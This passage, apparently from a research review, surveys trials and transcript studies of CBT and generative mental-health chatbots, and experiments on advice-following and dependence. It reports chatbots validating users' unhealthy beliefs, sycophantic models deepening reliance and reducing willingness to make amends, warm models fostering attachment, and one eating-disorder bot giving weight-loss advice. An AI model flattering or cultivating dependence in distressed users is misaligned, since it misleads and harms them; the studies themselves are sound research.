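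The two reviews included different trials with different comparison groups, and their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between 0.40 and 0.21 does not establish that CBT scripts work better than generative conversation. Some generative chatbots, such as Therabot and Limbic's app, also use CBT.

The comparison group seems to matter more than the technology. Therabot beat a waiting list by 3.5 points on depression, and Woebot beat an e-book without CBT by 2.5. Limbic's app did no better than workbooks with CBT, and in Kuta's trial a structured chatbot did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. These trials differ in many other ways, but we would expect this order if much of a CBT chatbot's benefit came from things that other kinds of help also provide. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* similarly found that, among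 university students, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 compared with passive or low-intensity controls, while the two trials that compared MYLO with another chatbot found no reliable difference.

Ordinary ChatGPT's advantage over no treatment in Kuta's trial was 0.44, the same as Woebot's advantage over the e-book and close to the pooled effect of CBT chatbots. It was also slightly smaller than the effect of human supportive therapy compared with control conditions. Comparisons across separate trials are rough, but these results can be explained without assuming that the CBT lessons have any special effect on depression.

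The results for anxiety are harder for defenders of the directive style to explain. Among human therapists, nondirective therapy trailed directive therapy most in anxiety disorders, so a good CBT chatbot should have its clearest advantage there. The pooled effect of nearly zero suggests that these apps lack something CBT therapists provide, possibly exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* lists the techniques in one Woebot trial as psychoeducation, mood tracking, cognitive restructuring, behavioural activation and mindfulness. The list doesn't include exposure, so users could learn a lot about anxiety while still avoiding what they fear.

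The student review found an anxiety benefit of 0.44, which complicates this explanation. However, it pooled only four comparisons, all with passive or low-intensity controls. The estimate for CBT chatbots deserves more weight because it is more precise and comes from about twice as many trials. Still, the two estimates differ enough that one good trial of an exposure-based chatbot would be more useful than another review.

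### Harm, dependence and what happened afterwards

The trials reported little safety data. The first Woebot trial gave helpline numbers to users who mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but it did not report adverse events by group. The London trial of Wysa included safety among its secondary outcomes, and McFadyen and colleagues concluded that Limbic's app was as safe as the workbooks. According to its listing on Syfrah, the Limbic trial excluded anyone who considered themselves at risk of harming themselves or others, so this finding does not cover the people most likely to come to harm.

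Even with careful reporting, trials this small can miss uncommon harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 100, a trial with 106 users would have about a one-in-three chance of including no cases. An app can also change after its trial, as happened with Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot that later gave users weight-loss advice. In the Rosie trial, participants who were pregnant when they joined reported 40% more pregnancy complications with the chatbot than with the book club. The researchers suggested that this could be due to chance or to Rosie making people more aware of symptoms. The difference did not appear when they analyzed all the time points.

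None of the main trials of Woebot, Wysa, Therabot, Limbic's app or Rosie included dependence as an outcome. Most measured use, and usually treated more use as a success. The extra time Limbic's users spent on the app might be harmless enjoyment, useful practice or the beginning of a habit. Asking users whether they had tried to cut down, or whether they could now do a thought record without the app, would help to distinguish these.

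Follow-up was mostly too short to test whether gains last without the chatbot. Fitzpatrick and colleagues collected no data after the two-week trial, and Yesil reports that few trials of generative chatbots went beyond three months. Heinz and colleagues measured symptoms a month after the daily prompts ended, but people could still use Therabot during that month, so the result doesn't show whether they had learned to cope or still relied on the chatbot. The late advantage for CBT in Sheffield is better evidence that people can cope on their own, because therapy there had ended for most patients.

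Researchers could cheaply test whether users still need a chatbot after a course of treatment by randomly ending access for half of them and comparing the two halves a few months later. Woebot Health came close to such an experiment in 2025, when it closed its app to everyone at once. Questionnaires sent before the closure and again that autumn could have shown how many people managed just as well without the app.

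## Transcript studies of how language models counsel

The trials of CBT chatbots recorded how people felt before and after using an app, but most did not record what the app wrote to them. That gap matters most for generative chatbots, which follow instructions about style only loosely. Some researchers have therefore studied transcripts and labelled what the model does in each reply. Their results describe how the chatbot behaves but don't measure whether it helps users.

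### How researchers code a session

Most coding systems divide a session into turns, and coders label what each of the counsellor's turns does. For example, "So the evenings are the worst part. What happens once you get home?" would count as both a reflection and a question.

Researchers who study motivational interviewing often use the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). Coders count behaviours such as questions and simple or complex reflections. They also score the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on a relational scale (empathy and partnership) and a technical scale (how well the counsellor draws out change talk). The MITI measures how closely a counsellor keeps to motivational interviewing, so a good CBT session could score badly on it.

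The Multitheoretical List of Therapeutic Interventions (MULTI) is neutral between methods of therapy. Its 60-item version uses plain language to describe things a therapist might do, and groups them under eight headings, including cognitive, behavioural, psychodynamic and person-centred therapy. It records what therapists do but doesn't rate how well they do it. Its designers intended it for whole sessions, so researchers have to adapt it to label single turns. Baldo and colleagues did this by condensing it into their ten moves.

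Because coding takes judgement, researchers usually have several people code the same turns and then measure their agreement. A simple percentage can mislead, since two coders who label nearly everything a question will often agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When a turn can have several labels, the disagreement is one minus the proportion of labels that both coders chose. If one coder marks the turn about evenings as a reflection and a question, and another marks it only as a question, they share one label out of two, so their disagreement is 0.5. If disagreement averages 0.3 over a whole transcript and chance would produce 0.8, alpha is 1 − 0.3/0.8, or about 0.63.

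Five licensed psychologists coded 868 therapist turns from human sessions for Baldo and colleagues. Their agreement averaged 0.63, which is modest, since Krippendorff recommended at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. Across all the transcripts they coded, including simulated ones, agreement was 0.71 for questions and 0.65 for reflections and similar replies, but only 0.34 for challenges to a client's belief. Claims about how often chatbots challenge beliefs, a central part of CBT, are therefore less certain than claims about how often they ask questions.

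### Early models: more advice and fewer questions

The earliest of these studies suggested that language models counselled like poor or inexperienced therapists. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Chiu and colleagues classified replies from GPT-4 and Llama 2 and found that they often resembled low-quality human therapy. Unlike such therapy, however, the replies often reflected on clients' needs and strengths.

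*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) used MULTI to compare 17 licensed therapists with seven chatbots, including ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. Each therapist and chatbot answered the same two series of messages. One came from a person whose family and girlfriend were in conflict, and the other from a depressed and socially anxious person who later mentioned suicide.

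| Average over both conversations | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught or explained | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmed something the client did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassured | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The chatbots wrote more than three times as much as the therapists, which left room for more kinds of intervention and may explain some of the extra suggestions, teaching and reassurance. Greater length can't explain why they asked for detail only half as often. The next message was the same regardless of the reply, so the study couldn't show what better questions would have brought out.

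These chatbots gave a lot of advice and reassurance, both of which Rogers ruled out. One therapist said Replika gave advice like a trainee who tells clients what to do because they want to help. The therapists said they became directive themselves when a client was in danger, but the chatbots became less directive with the suicidal user.

In *Therapy as an NLP Task*, Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2026) compared human counsellors with GPT-4 over whole CBT sessions. They took 27 public sessions from Cheeseburger Therapy, a website where people with 25 to 40 hours of training counsel others by text chat. They gave the clients' messages from these sessions to GPT-4, with instructions based on the counsellors' training manual. Counsellors from the site had spent 18 months refining these instructions. Three clinical psychologists evaluated both versions of each session without knowing which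 counsellor was human.

GPT-4 set a clear agenda, explained CBT well and stayed on topic, while the human counsellors sometimes drifted, and one took a break to feed a neighbour's dog. But the psychologists found that GPT-4 was rigid, rushed into techniques, lectured and imposed solutions. When a client with panic attacks mentioned a child, GPT-4 did not ask about it, whereas the human counsellor asked and learned that the client had recently become a father and felt the cultural expectations that came with the role.

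The psychologists also found that GPT-4 validated clients' unhealthy beliefs too readily, and much more often than the human counsellors did. GPT-4 rigidly took clients through the steps of CBT at its own pace, yet accepted some of the beliefs that CBT is supposed to test. Instructing a model to use a directive method is therefore not enough to prevent sycophancy.

The design probably made GPT-4 look worse at collaboration than it would have been with a live client. The clients' messages were fixed, so clients could not interrupt a lecture or answer a new question. When GPT-4 did not ask for a detail that the human counsellor had asked for, Iftikhar and colleagues left out the client's message containing it. Because of these constraints, they did not report numerical competence scores.

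A study with live users found faults similar to those that Iftikhar and colleagues described, so those faults were not simply a result of feeding old messages to a model. *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 95 conversations between 19 young adults with mostly mild symptoms and CRBot, a GPT-4 chatbot designed to help people identify a distorted thought, test it and find a more balanced one. Four mental health professionals who read the conversations thought that CRBot followed these steps and asked good Socratic questions, but criticised it for giving advice, asking leading questions and being too positive.

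### Newer models: many questions and little teaching

In a study published in August 2026, Baldo and colleagues at the health technology company Sword Health tested three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra. In one test, a model received part of a real therapy session and wrote the therapist's next turn. The sessions used CBT or closely related therapies and came from a collection published for research and training. In the other test, the model led a whole session with a client simulated by another model.

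Another language model labelled the turns, and it agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another. The table shows the percentage of turns that contained each of seven moves, averaged over the three models.

| Move | Human therapists | Models continuing a human session | Models leading a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | 27.4 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Reflecting, validating or summarising | 56.6 | 18.2 | 44.8 |
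| Interpreting | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Challenging a belief | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Planning an action | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Teaching or practising a skill | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Explaining (psychoeducation) | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The models asked far more questions than the therapists did. In one session, a recently divorced client described feeling depressed and anxious, and the therapist suggested focusing on the depression. Of 16 replies the models generated at this point, 14 only asked for more information, such as how long ago the divorce had happened.

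The models continued exercises that a human therapist had begun, but almost never started any themselves. This explains why they taught skills about as often as therapists in the first test and hardly at all in the second. A test in which a model only writes the next line of a good session can therefore overestimate how well it would lead a session.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GLM 5.2 was closest to the human therapists. GPT 5.6 Terra asked about half as many questions when it led the session as when it continued a human therapist's session, and it explained and planned much more than the other two models.

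Asking many questions does not make a model client-centred, because each question sets the topic the client will talk about next. Rogers originally excluded questioning altogether. A counsellor who keeps asking for details without reflecting the answers directs the process, as an interviewer does, but offers little understanding and no technique.

The human therapists' CBT also did not consist mainly of instruction. Teaching a skill, explaining, challenging and planning each appeared in fewer than one in ten of their turns. A CBT chatbot could therefore spend most of its turns listening and still be directive, because it could set the agenda and the exercises in a few turns.

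Those figures probably overstate how much the therapists reflected. The coding instructions count a lone "okay" as shared understanding, the category that includes reflections. People often say "okay" in spoken sessions, but it is probably less common in a model's typed replies. The transcripts may also contain more teaching than ordinary therapy does, because the researchers removed any that did not illustrate CBT or a related therapy well.

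### Long replies in simulated crises

Another study from August 2026 found what looks like the opposite problem. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) simulated seven people who had learned that day that a close relative had dementia and who had no family or friends to support them. The characters differed in traits such as resilience and reactance. Each one talked to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek V3.2, which produced 28 conversations of up to ten turns per side.

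All four models wrote more than the simulated person, from 1.8 to 3.3 times as much. Their replies averaged about 280 to 590 words, and 89% exceeded 160 words. Fonseca and colleagues argue that replies this long are poorly suited to a crisis because people under acute stress can take in less information.

The study also found that the models offered solutions before exploring the person's situation, but only one did so often. Mistral Medium did this 4.3 times per conversation on average, while the other three did it once or less. The models almost never moved past an emotional disclosure without acknowledging it.

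A single language model, GPT-5.4, rated whether the problem-solving was premature and assigned the MITI scores. Relational scores ranged from 2.1 for Mistral Medium to 3.9 for DeepSeek V3.2, and technical scores from 2.6 to 3.0. No clinician checked these ratings, and Fonseca and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as one of the models it rated. The word counts are the most reliable result because they don't depend on GPT-5.4's ratings.

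The four models clearly behaved differently in several ways, but the study did not detect a difference in how much they reduced the simulated person's distress. With only seven characters, it could easily have missed one. The distress levels were also only GPT-5.4's estimates from the wording of the messages, since a simulated person feels no distress.

### Why the two studies from August 2026 disagree

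Baldo and colleagues found that models asked too many questions and didn't teach enough. In the study by Fonseca and colleagues, models said too much and sometimes gave advice too soon. The models' instructions are the most likely reason for the difference. Baldo and colleagues limited each reply to two sentences and told the model to do only one thing per turn, such as asking a question or reflecting. They also said that a single question was a valid turn and that the model should explore specifics. Teaching a skill in two sentences is hard, so these rules probably led the model to ask more questions and teach less.

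Fonseca and colleagues used the providers' minimal default instructions, which left the models much freer to choose the length of their replies. Their study is closer to what happens when someone in distress opens a general-purpose chatbot, although consumer apps add other instructions and safeguards. Baldo and colleagues' study applies more to a chatbot that a developer has instructed to be brief.

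The results also overlap more than the main findings suggest. In the crisis conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also asked much more than it reflected, with about 0.27 reflections for every question. Baldo and colleagues measured which moves appeared in a turn, while a word count measures the length of the whole reply. A reply can contain several paragraphs of information and still end with a question.

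The simulated clients also differed. In Baldo and colleagues' study, they had to write no more than one or two sentences at a time, send at least 40 messages and express doubts about any suggestion. Short messages give a counsellor little to reflect and invite another question. The simulated people in the crisis study wrote much more, roughly 150 to 190 words per message, calculated by dividing the models' average reply length by the ratio of model words to user words.

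Real users may write far less than that. CRBot's users averaged about 12 words per message. CRBot averaged only 29, but still wrote 2.6 times as much as they did. A high ratio can therefore result from short user messages as well as long replies. If the four crisis models had written replies of the same length to 12-word messages, their ratios would have been above 20.

The setting may also matter. Someone who has just heard a frightening diagnosis may need practical information, which models give in longer answers. In the study by Baldo and colleagues, the models were continuing a course of therapy and had notes from earlier sessions. In one of the two tests, they also had a human therapist's previous turns, which they could imitate.

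The newer models may also have a different style from the older ones, but this is a less convincing main explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 are successive versions released less than six months apart, and both asked many more questions than they made reflections. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing the same models with both sets of instructions and the same clients. For now, the best guess is that current models write at length by default and mostly ask questions when told to be brief.

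### Steering a model's style

The two-sentence limit seems to have had a large effect, but Baldo and colleagues found that describing the ten moves in the instructions had very little. A length limit can be applied to every reply in the same way, while using a list of ten moves requires selecting the one that suits the moment.

Offering the moves as tools worked better. A tool is normally a function that a model can call, such as a web search. Having to call one made the model select a move before wording its reply. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between how often the model and the human therapists used each move.

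| Model | No list of moves | Moves listed in the instructions | Moves offered as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 9.3 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

GPT 5.6 Terra changed greatly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only slightly, so a developer can't assume the method will work equally well with every model. When continuing human sessions, the models with tools asked fewer questions and reflected more. The tools had much less effect on teaching. In sessions the models led, the share of turns that taught a skill rose from 0.3% to 1.9%, still well below the human therapists' 8.3%. A developer who wants a model to deliver CBT may need a separate program that decides when to begin an exercise.

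The tools also made the models somewhat more likely to choose the same move as the human therapist at the same point in a session. When a model wrote four possible replies, at least one matched the therapist's move in 63% of cases with the tools and 55% without. Several replies may be reasonable at any point, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake.

*Steering the Compass* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach for CBT. One model chose from eight strategies, such as listening or reframing a thought, and a second model wrote a reply using that strategy's definition. Choosing a strategy first brought the replies closer to the reference replies in a large collection of CBT conversations. However, a language model had generated those conversations, using real sessions from Cheeseburger Therapy as examples. The result therefore shows that this approach helps a model imitate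 this kind of session, but not that clients would prefer the replies or gain more from them.

The same method could help keep a chatbot nondirective. A developer could give it tools for reflecting and asking open questions, but none for advising or setting homework. Baldo and colleagues did not test this. Raters would still have to check the replies, because a model could call the reflection tool and then write advice.

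### Ratings of CBT competence

Some researchers rate how skilfully a chatbot conducts a session instead of counting its moves, usually with Young and Beck's Cognitive Therapy Scale. Raters score 11 skills from 0 to 6, including setting an agenda, understanding the client, collaborating and guiding the client to discoveries. The maximum total is 66, and researchers commonly treat 40 as the threshold for competence.

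In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026), 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress each had one session of CBT with a chatbot. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the participants were students, and that each session lasted 30 minutes and averaged 49 messages. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot when to move to the next of four stages: getting acquainted, understanding the problem, trying a technique and finishing.

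Trained graduate students rated the transcripts. The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared the chatbot with only the six best human studies. The chatbot's average was respectable, but slightly fewer than half of its sessions (30 of 65) met the 40-point threshold.

The comparison with humans is indirect. The human therapists had different clients and raters, and the students who rated the chatbot knew it was a chatbot. Dolan also notes that the scale's designers meant it for recordings, in which raters can hear a therapist's tone of voice.

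Herbener and colleagues found the chatbot stronger than human therapists at general skills such as empathy and collaboration, and weaker at CBT techniques. Iftikhar and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. The different comparison groups may explain much of this, since GPT-4's structure would compare better with that of volunteers with a few dozen hours of training than with that of professional therapists. Herbener's participants could also respond to the chatbot, which gave it a chance to collaborate. Both studies found that chatbots had trouble adapting CBT to the individual and guiding people to their own conclusions. A client who doesn't reach a conclusion independently is more likely to receive one from the chatbot.

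Limbic obtained higher ratings in a randomised trial, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*). According to a summary for parents by Emora Health, the researchers assigned 227 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety to a text-based CBT session with an ordinary language model, the same model with Limbic's added software, or one of six licensed CBT therapists. Limbic calls the software a cognitive layer, and the summary compares it to a clinical supervisor.

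Clinicians rated the sessions without knowing who had conducted them. According to Limbic's announcement on Business Wire, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all did better with the added software than without it, and outperformed the therapists. Limbic puts the advantage over ordinary models at 43%. Comparing each model with and without the software is more informative than comparing it with therapists, because the model stays the same. The result supports the view that a model can do better when a program guides the session.

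The comparison with therapists is less secure. It included only six therapists, and therapists who normally talk to clients in person may be slower and less expressive when they type. Limbic also sells the software and employs the researchers, although the blind ratings offer some protection against bias.

Even a perfect score would not show whether a chatbot should be directive. Therapists earn points on the Cognitive Therapy Scale for setting an agenda and applying CBT techniques, so Rogers would have scored poorly on it even at his best. A high rating shows that a chatbot delivers a directive therapy well, but not that the therapy suits the user. The MITI has the opposite bias and would underrate a chatbot that taught skills well without drawing out the user's own reasons for change.

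Ratings also don't reliably show whether counseling helps. A researcher interviewed by the University of Toronto Department of Psychiatry about a 2026 study of motivational interviewing warned that sounding supportive is not the same as providing safe and effective therapy. Elliott's meta-analysis found almost no relation between human therapists' empathic reflections and their clients' outcomes. In Limbic's other trial, by McFadyen and colleagues, the generative app kept people engaged much longer than CBT workbooks did, but the two groups' symptoms improved by about the same amount.

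## Experiments and usage records on dependence

Dependence on a chatbot develops over many conversations, so ratings of transcripts can't detect it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with general-purpose models. These experiments varied features related to directiveness, such as how warm the model was or how readily it agreed with people, but none compared a directive chatbot with a nondirective one.

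### Three kinds of dependence

Users may become emotionally attached to a chatbot, let it make decisions for them, or lose the ability to cope without it. These forms of dependence can occur separately. For example, someone may ask a chatbot what to do about every quarrel without feeling attached to it.

| Kind of dependence | How researchers can measure it | Style predicted to cause it |
|---|---|---|
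| Emotional attachment | Questions about needing the chatbot or feeling sad when conversations end | Nondirective, if its sympathy rewards people for coming back |
| Handing over decisions | Whether people follow its advice, accept its bad suggestions or prefer it to friends as an adviser | Directive, because it supplies answers |
| Loss of coping skill | How well people handle a new problem without the chatbot | Directive, according to Rogers's school; nondirective, according to defenders of CBT |

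The prediction about attachment is the weakest, because warmth is not part of what makes a helper nondirective. ELIZA followed the user's lead without any warmth, and Woebot's users reported a bond with a program that gave them lessons. A chatbot can also agree with everything a user says whether or not it gives advice. Warmth, agreement and advice are therefore separate variables, and an experiment that changes one provides little evidence about the other two.

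### Following a chatbot's advice

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the experiment that comes closest to varying directiveness. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,302 British adults who each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the model advised them. A comparison group talked about hobbies, and the model made suggestions about those too. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group.

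Following advice once is not dependence, because a person can weigh a suggestion and decide that it is good. More worryingly, people didn't become clearly more cautious as the stakes rose. More than 60% still followed advice that a language model had rated as high-stakes, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. But only 0.09% of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter removed these before anyone saw them, so the trial can't show whether people would have rejected bad advice.

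People who got advice on a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than people who chatted about hobbies, and about the same at the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better.

Luettgau and colleagues also told some versions of the model to give actionable advice and others to give general advice. This made no detectable difference to how many people followed the advice or how they felt. This is weak evidence that directiveness doesn't matter, because the instruction hardly changed the conversations. Its estimated effect on the amount of advice was 0.02, compared with 0.52 for discussing a personal problem instead of a hobby. The study also didn't include a version that only reflected and asked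 questions.

One conversation also can't show whether people rely on a chatbot more as they get used to it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind with 992 people, who talked to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a questionnaire, and a third had neither.

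Over the five days, participants came to feel closer to the model and more willing to take its advice, whichever version they used. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Users of the version with memory and the version with neither memory nor a profile had become less comfortable asking people, but users of the version with a profile had not. These changes may be early signs of people handing over decisions to chatbots. However, every participant used a chatbot, so answering the same questions twice, or spending a week thinking about difficult relationships, might have had a similar effect without one.

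The researchers also tested over-reliance directly. They asked participants to list unusual uses for a household object, let the model suggest some, and implied that part of a bonus depended on giving plausible answers. Some of the model's suggestions were impossible, and participants accepted about as many of these whichever version they had used, so personalisation did not make them noticeably less critical.

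The study may also show reactance. After the first conversation, people were less willing to take advice from the two personalised versions than from the impersonal one (d = −0.35 and −0.41), though the gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that advice may feel presumptuous from a program that seems to know the user too soon. If they are right, people do resist a chatbot's advice at first, but this resistance may not protect them for long.

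All three versions advised people about their relationships, so the study varied personalisation but not directiveness. It can show what happens over a week of advice, but not whether reflections would have led to different results.

### Warmth and emotional attachment

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behavior toward the user. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to this behavior, then added or subtracted the pattern, called a steering vector, to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions' replies included jokes, claims of feelings and experiences, and expressions of interest in the user. Users cannot easily override the vector by asking the model to behave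 differently, as they can with an instruction in a prompt.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to use one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics. The table shows how much the version and the topic each changed people's answers on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding model | Emotional compared with political conversations |
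|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Relationship-seeking models also left people about six points sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the model between sessions and whether they acted on what it told them. The subject of the conversation affected reliance three times as much as the model's warmth did. A mental health chatbot has emotional conversations whatever its style, so some of this reliance may be hard for designers to avoid.

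Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm model, and the median model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than that. The relationship-seeking models' advantage in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points in the first conversation to four by the twentieth. Over the same month, people became sadder about conversations ending, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. The researchers interpret this combination as a sign of dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less.

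The researchers found this pattern in 23% of participants. That figure needs caution because they sorted people into four groups by whether their liking and their wanting rose or fell, and random variation alone would put many people in each group. The comparison between versions is more informative because chance should affect them all equally. It implies one additional person with the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

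This experiment tested warmth, and none of the five versions was told to give more or less advice than the others. A Rogerian counsellor shows warmth by paying attention to the client, but the relationship-seeking models also talked about themselves, so the resemblance is limited. A chatbot that reflects users' feelings without inventing its own might produce less attachment, but nobody has tested this.

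*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each of the nine groups combined one format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with one type of topic (personal, impersonal or anything they liked). The researchers measured emotional dependence from 1 to 5 with questions about needing the chatbot and being distressed without it. They used a separate scale to measure compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

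On a five-point scale, people assigned personal topics ended the month 0.06 points less emotionally dependent than those who chose their own. The two voice groups were 0.07 and 0.11 points less dependent than people who typed. These differences are tiny, and most people reported little dependence at any point.

The result for personal topics seems to conflict with the greater reliance that Kirk and colleagues found in emotional conversations, but the two trials made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues compared emotional conversations with political ones, while the other trial compared personal topics with a free choice of topic, which could include personal matters. The questions also differed, and a person can want to discuss problems with a chatbot without being distressed by its absence.

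Another problem is that Fang and colleagues compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, even though the type of chatbot affected how long people spent. People who typed averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and those who used the engaging voice averaged 6.2. If a voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them dependent, the comparison leaves out part of the harm.

Neither topic nor voice is close to directiveness. The trial's best hint about advice comes from an exploratory analysis that separately linked high dependence to heavy use and to use for practical purposes such as advice and explanations. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on the chatbot for decisions more than for comfort. That would support Rogers's side, but the analysis doesn't show that heavy use and practical use occurred in the same people.

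### Agreement and the wish to return

Agreement may encourage people to come back even if a chatbot isn't especially warm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a model's verdict on their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

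In both experiments, people trusted the agreeing model more and rated their willingness to use it again 13% higher. After the live conversations, they were more convinced that they had been in the right (by about one point on a seven-point scale) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by half a point).

The comparison exaggerates the effect of agreement alone, because the other model's responses faulted the person's behavior rather than staying neutral, and anyone might hesitate to return to an adviser like that. Willingness to return after one conversation is also very different from dependence, despite the paper's title, since people return to good advisers too.

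The experiment with imagined disputes separated agreement from friendliness by making half the replies sound like a close friend and half like a machine. Agreement changed how people judged the dispute, but the friendly tone did not. Agreement also made people more willing to return, though this effect was somewhat smaller when the reply was friendly. Making a chatbot's tone less friendly will therefore not necessarily remove the effects of its agreeing too much.

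*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment that lasted longer and used a better comparison. The researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. The neutral version offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second step removed any validating language from its replies. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

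People generally still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic version than among users of the neutral one (d = 0.19). Users of the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people. They reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice. These effects were small but appeared within three weeks, and they were no larger among people with weaker social ties.

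Feeling understood seems to explain much of the shift. With the neutral version, people felt 0.56 points less understood by the chatbot than by the people in their lives. With the sycophantic version, the gap was 0.13 points. This matters for nondirective chatbots because reflection is mainly meant to help people feel understood. The experiment can't show whether accurate reflections would have the same side effect as flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues varied how the model responded to people's views, and even the neutral version said more about the problem than Rogers would have.

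Letting people choose a style probably won't solve the problem. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did often said it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Heavy use as a cause or a sign of distress

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned topics and voices, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Heavy use may have made them lonelier by reducing the time they spent with other people. Lonely people may also have talked longer, or an event such as a breakup may have increased both loneliness and use.

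The analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but it couldn't adjust for later events, such as a breakup in the second week. Starting scores also strongly predicted final ones, so much of what looks like an effect of the chatbot was there from the beginning. The trial had no group without a chatbot to show how loneliness would have changed anyway. Ibrahim and colleagues note the same uncertainty about surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression.

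Experiments that fix the amount of use are less alarming. After a month of short daily conversations, Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models, and their confidence interval excludes any difference larger than 0.05 standard deviations. People who discussed emotional matters ended up slightly worse off (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. These results suggest that distress causes a good part of the heavy use seen in surveys. They don't show that heavy use is safe, because talking to a chatbot for three hours a night may affect people quite differently from talking to one for ten minutes.

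A survey of people's reasons for using chatbots supports the idea that distress leads to use. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries. Among those who had used a chatbot for emotional support, 49% had used it to manage stress or anxiety and 18% for companionship. They valued chatbots' constant availability most.

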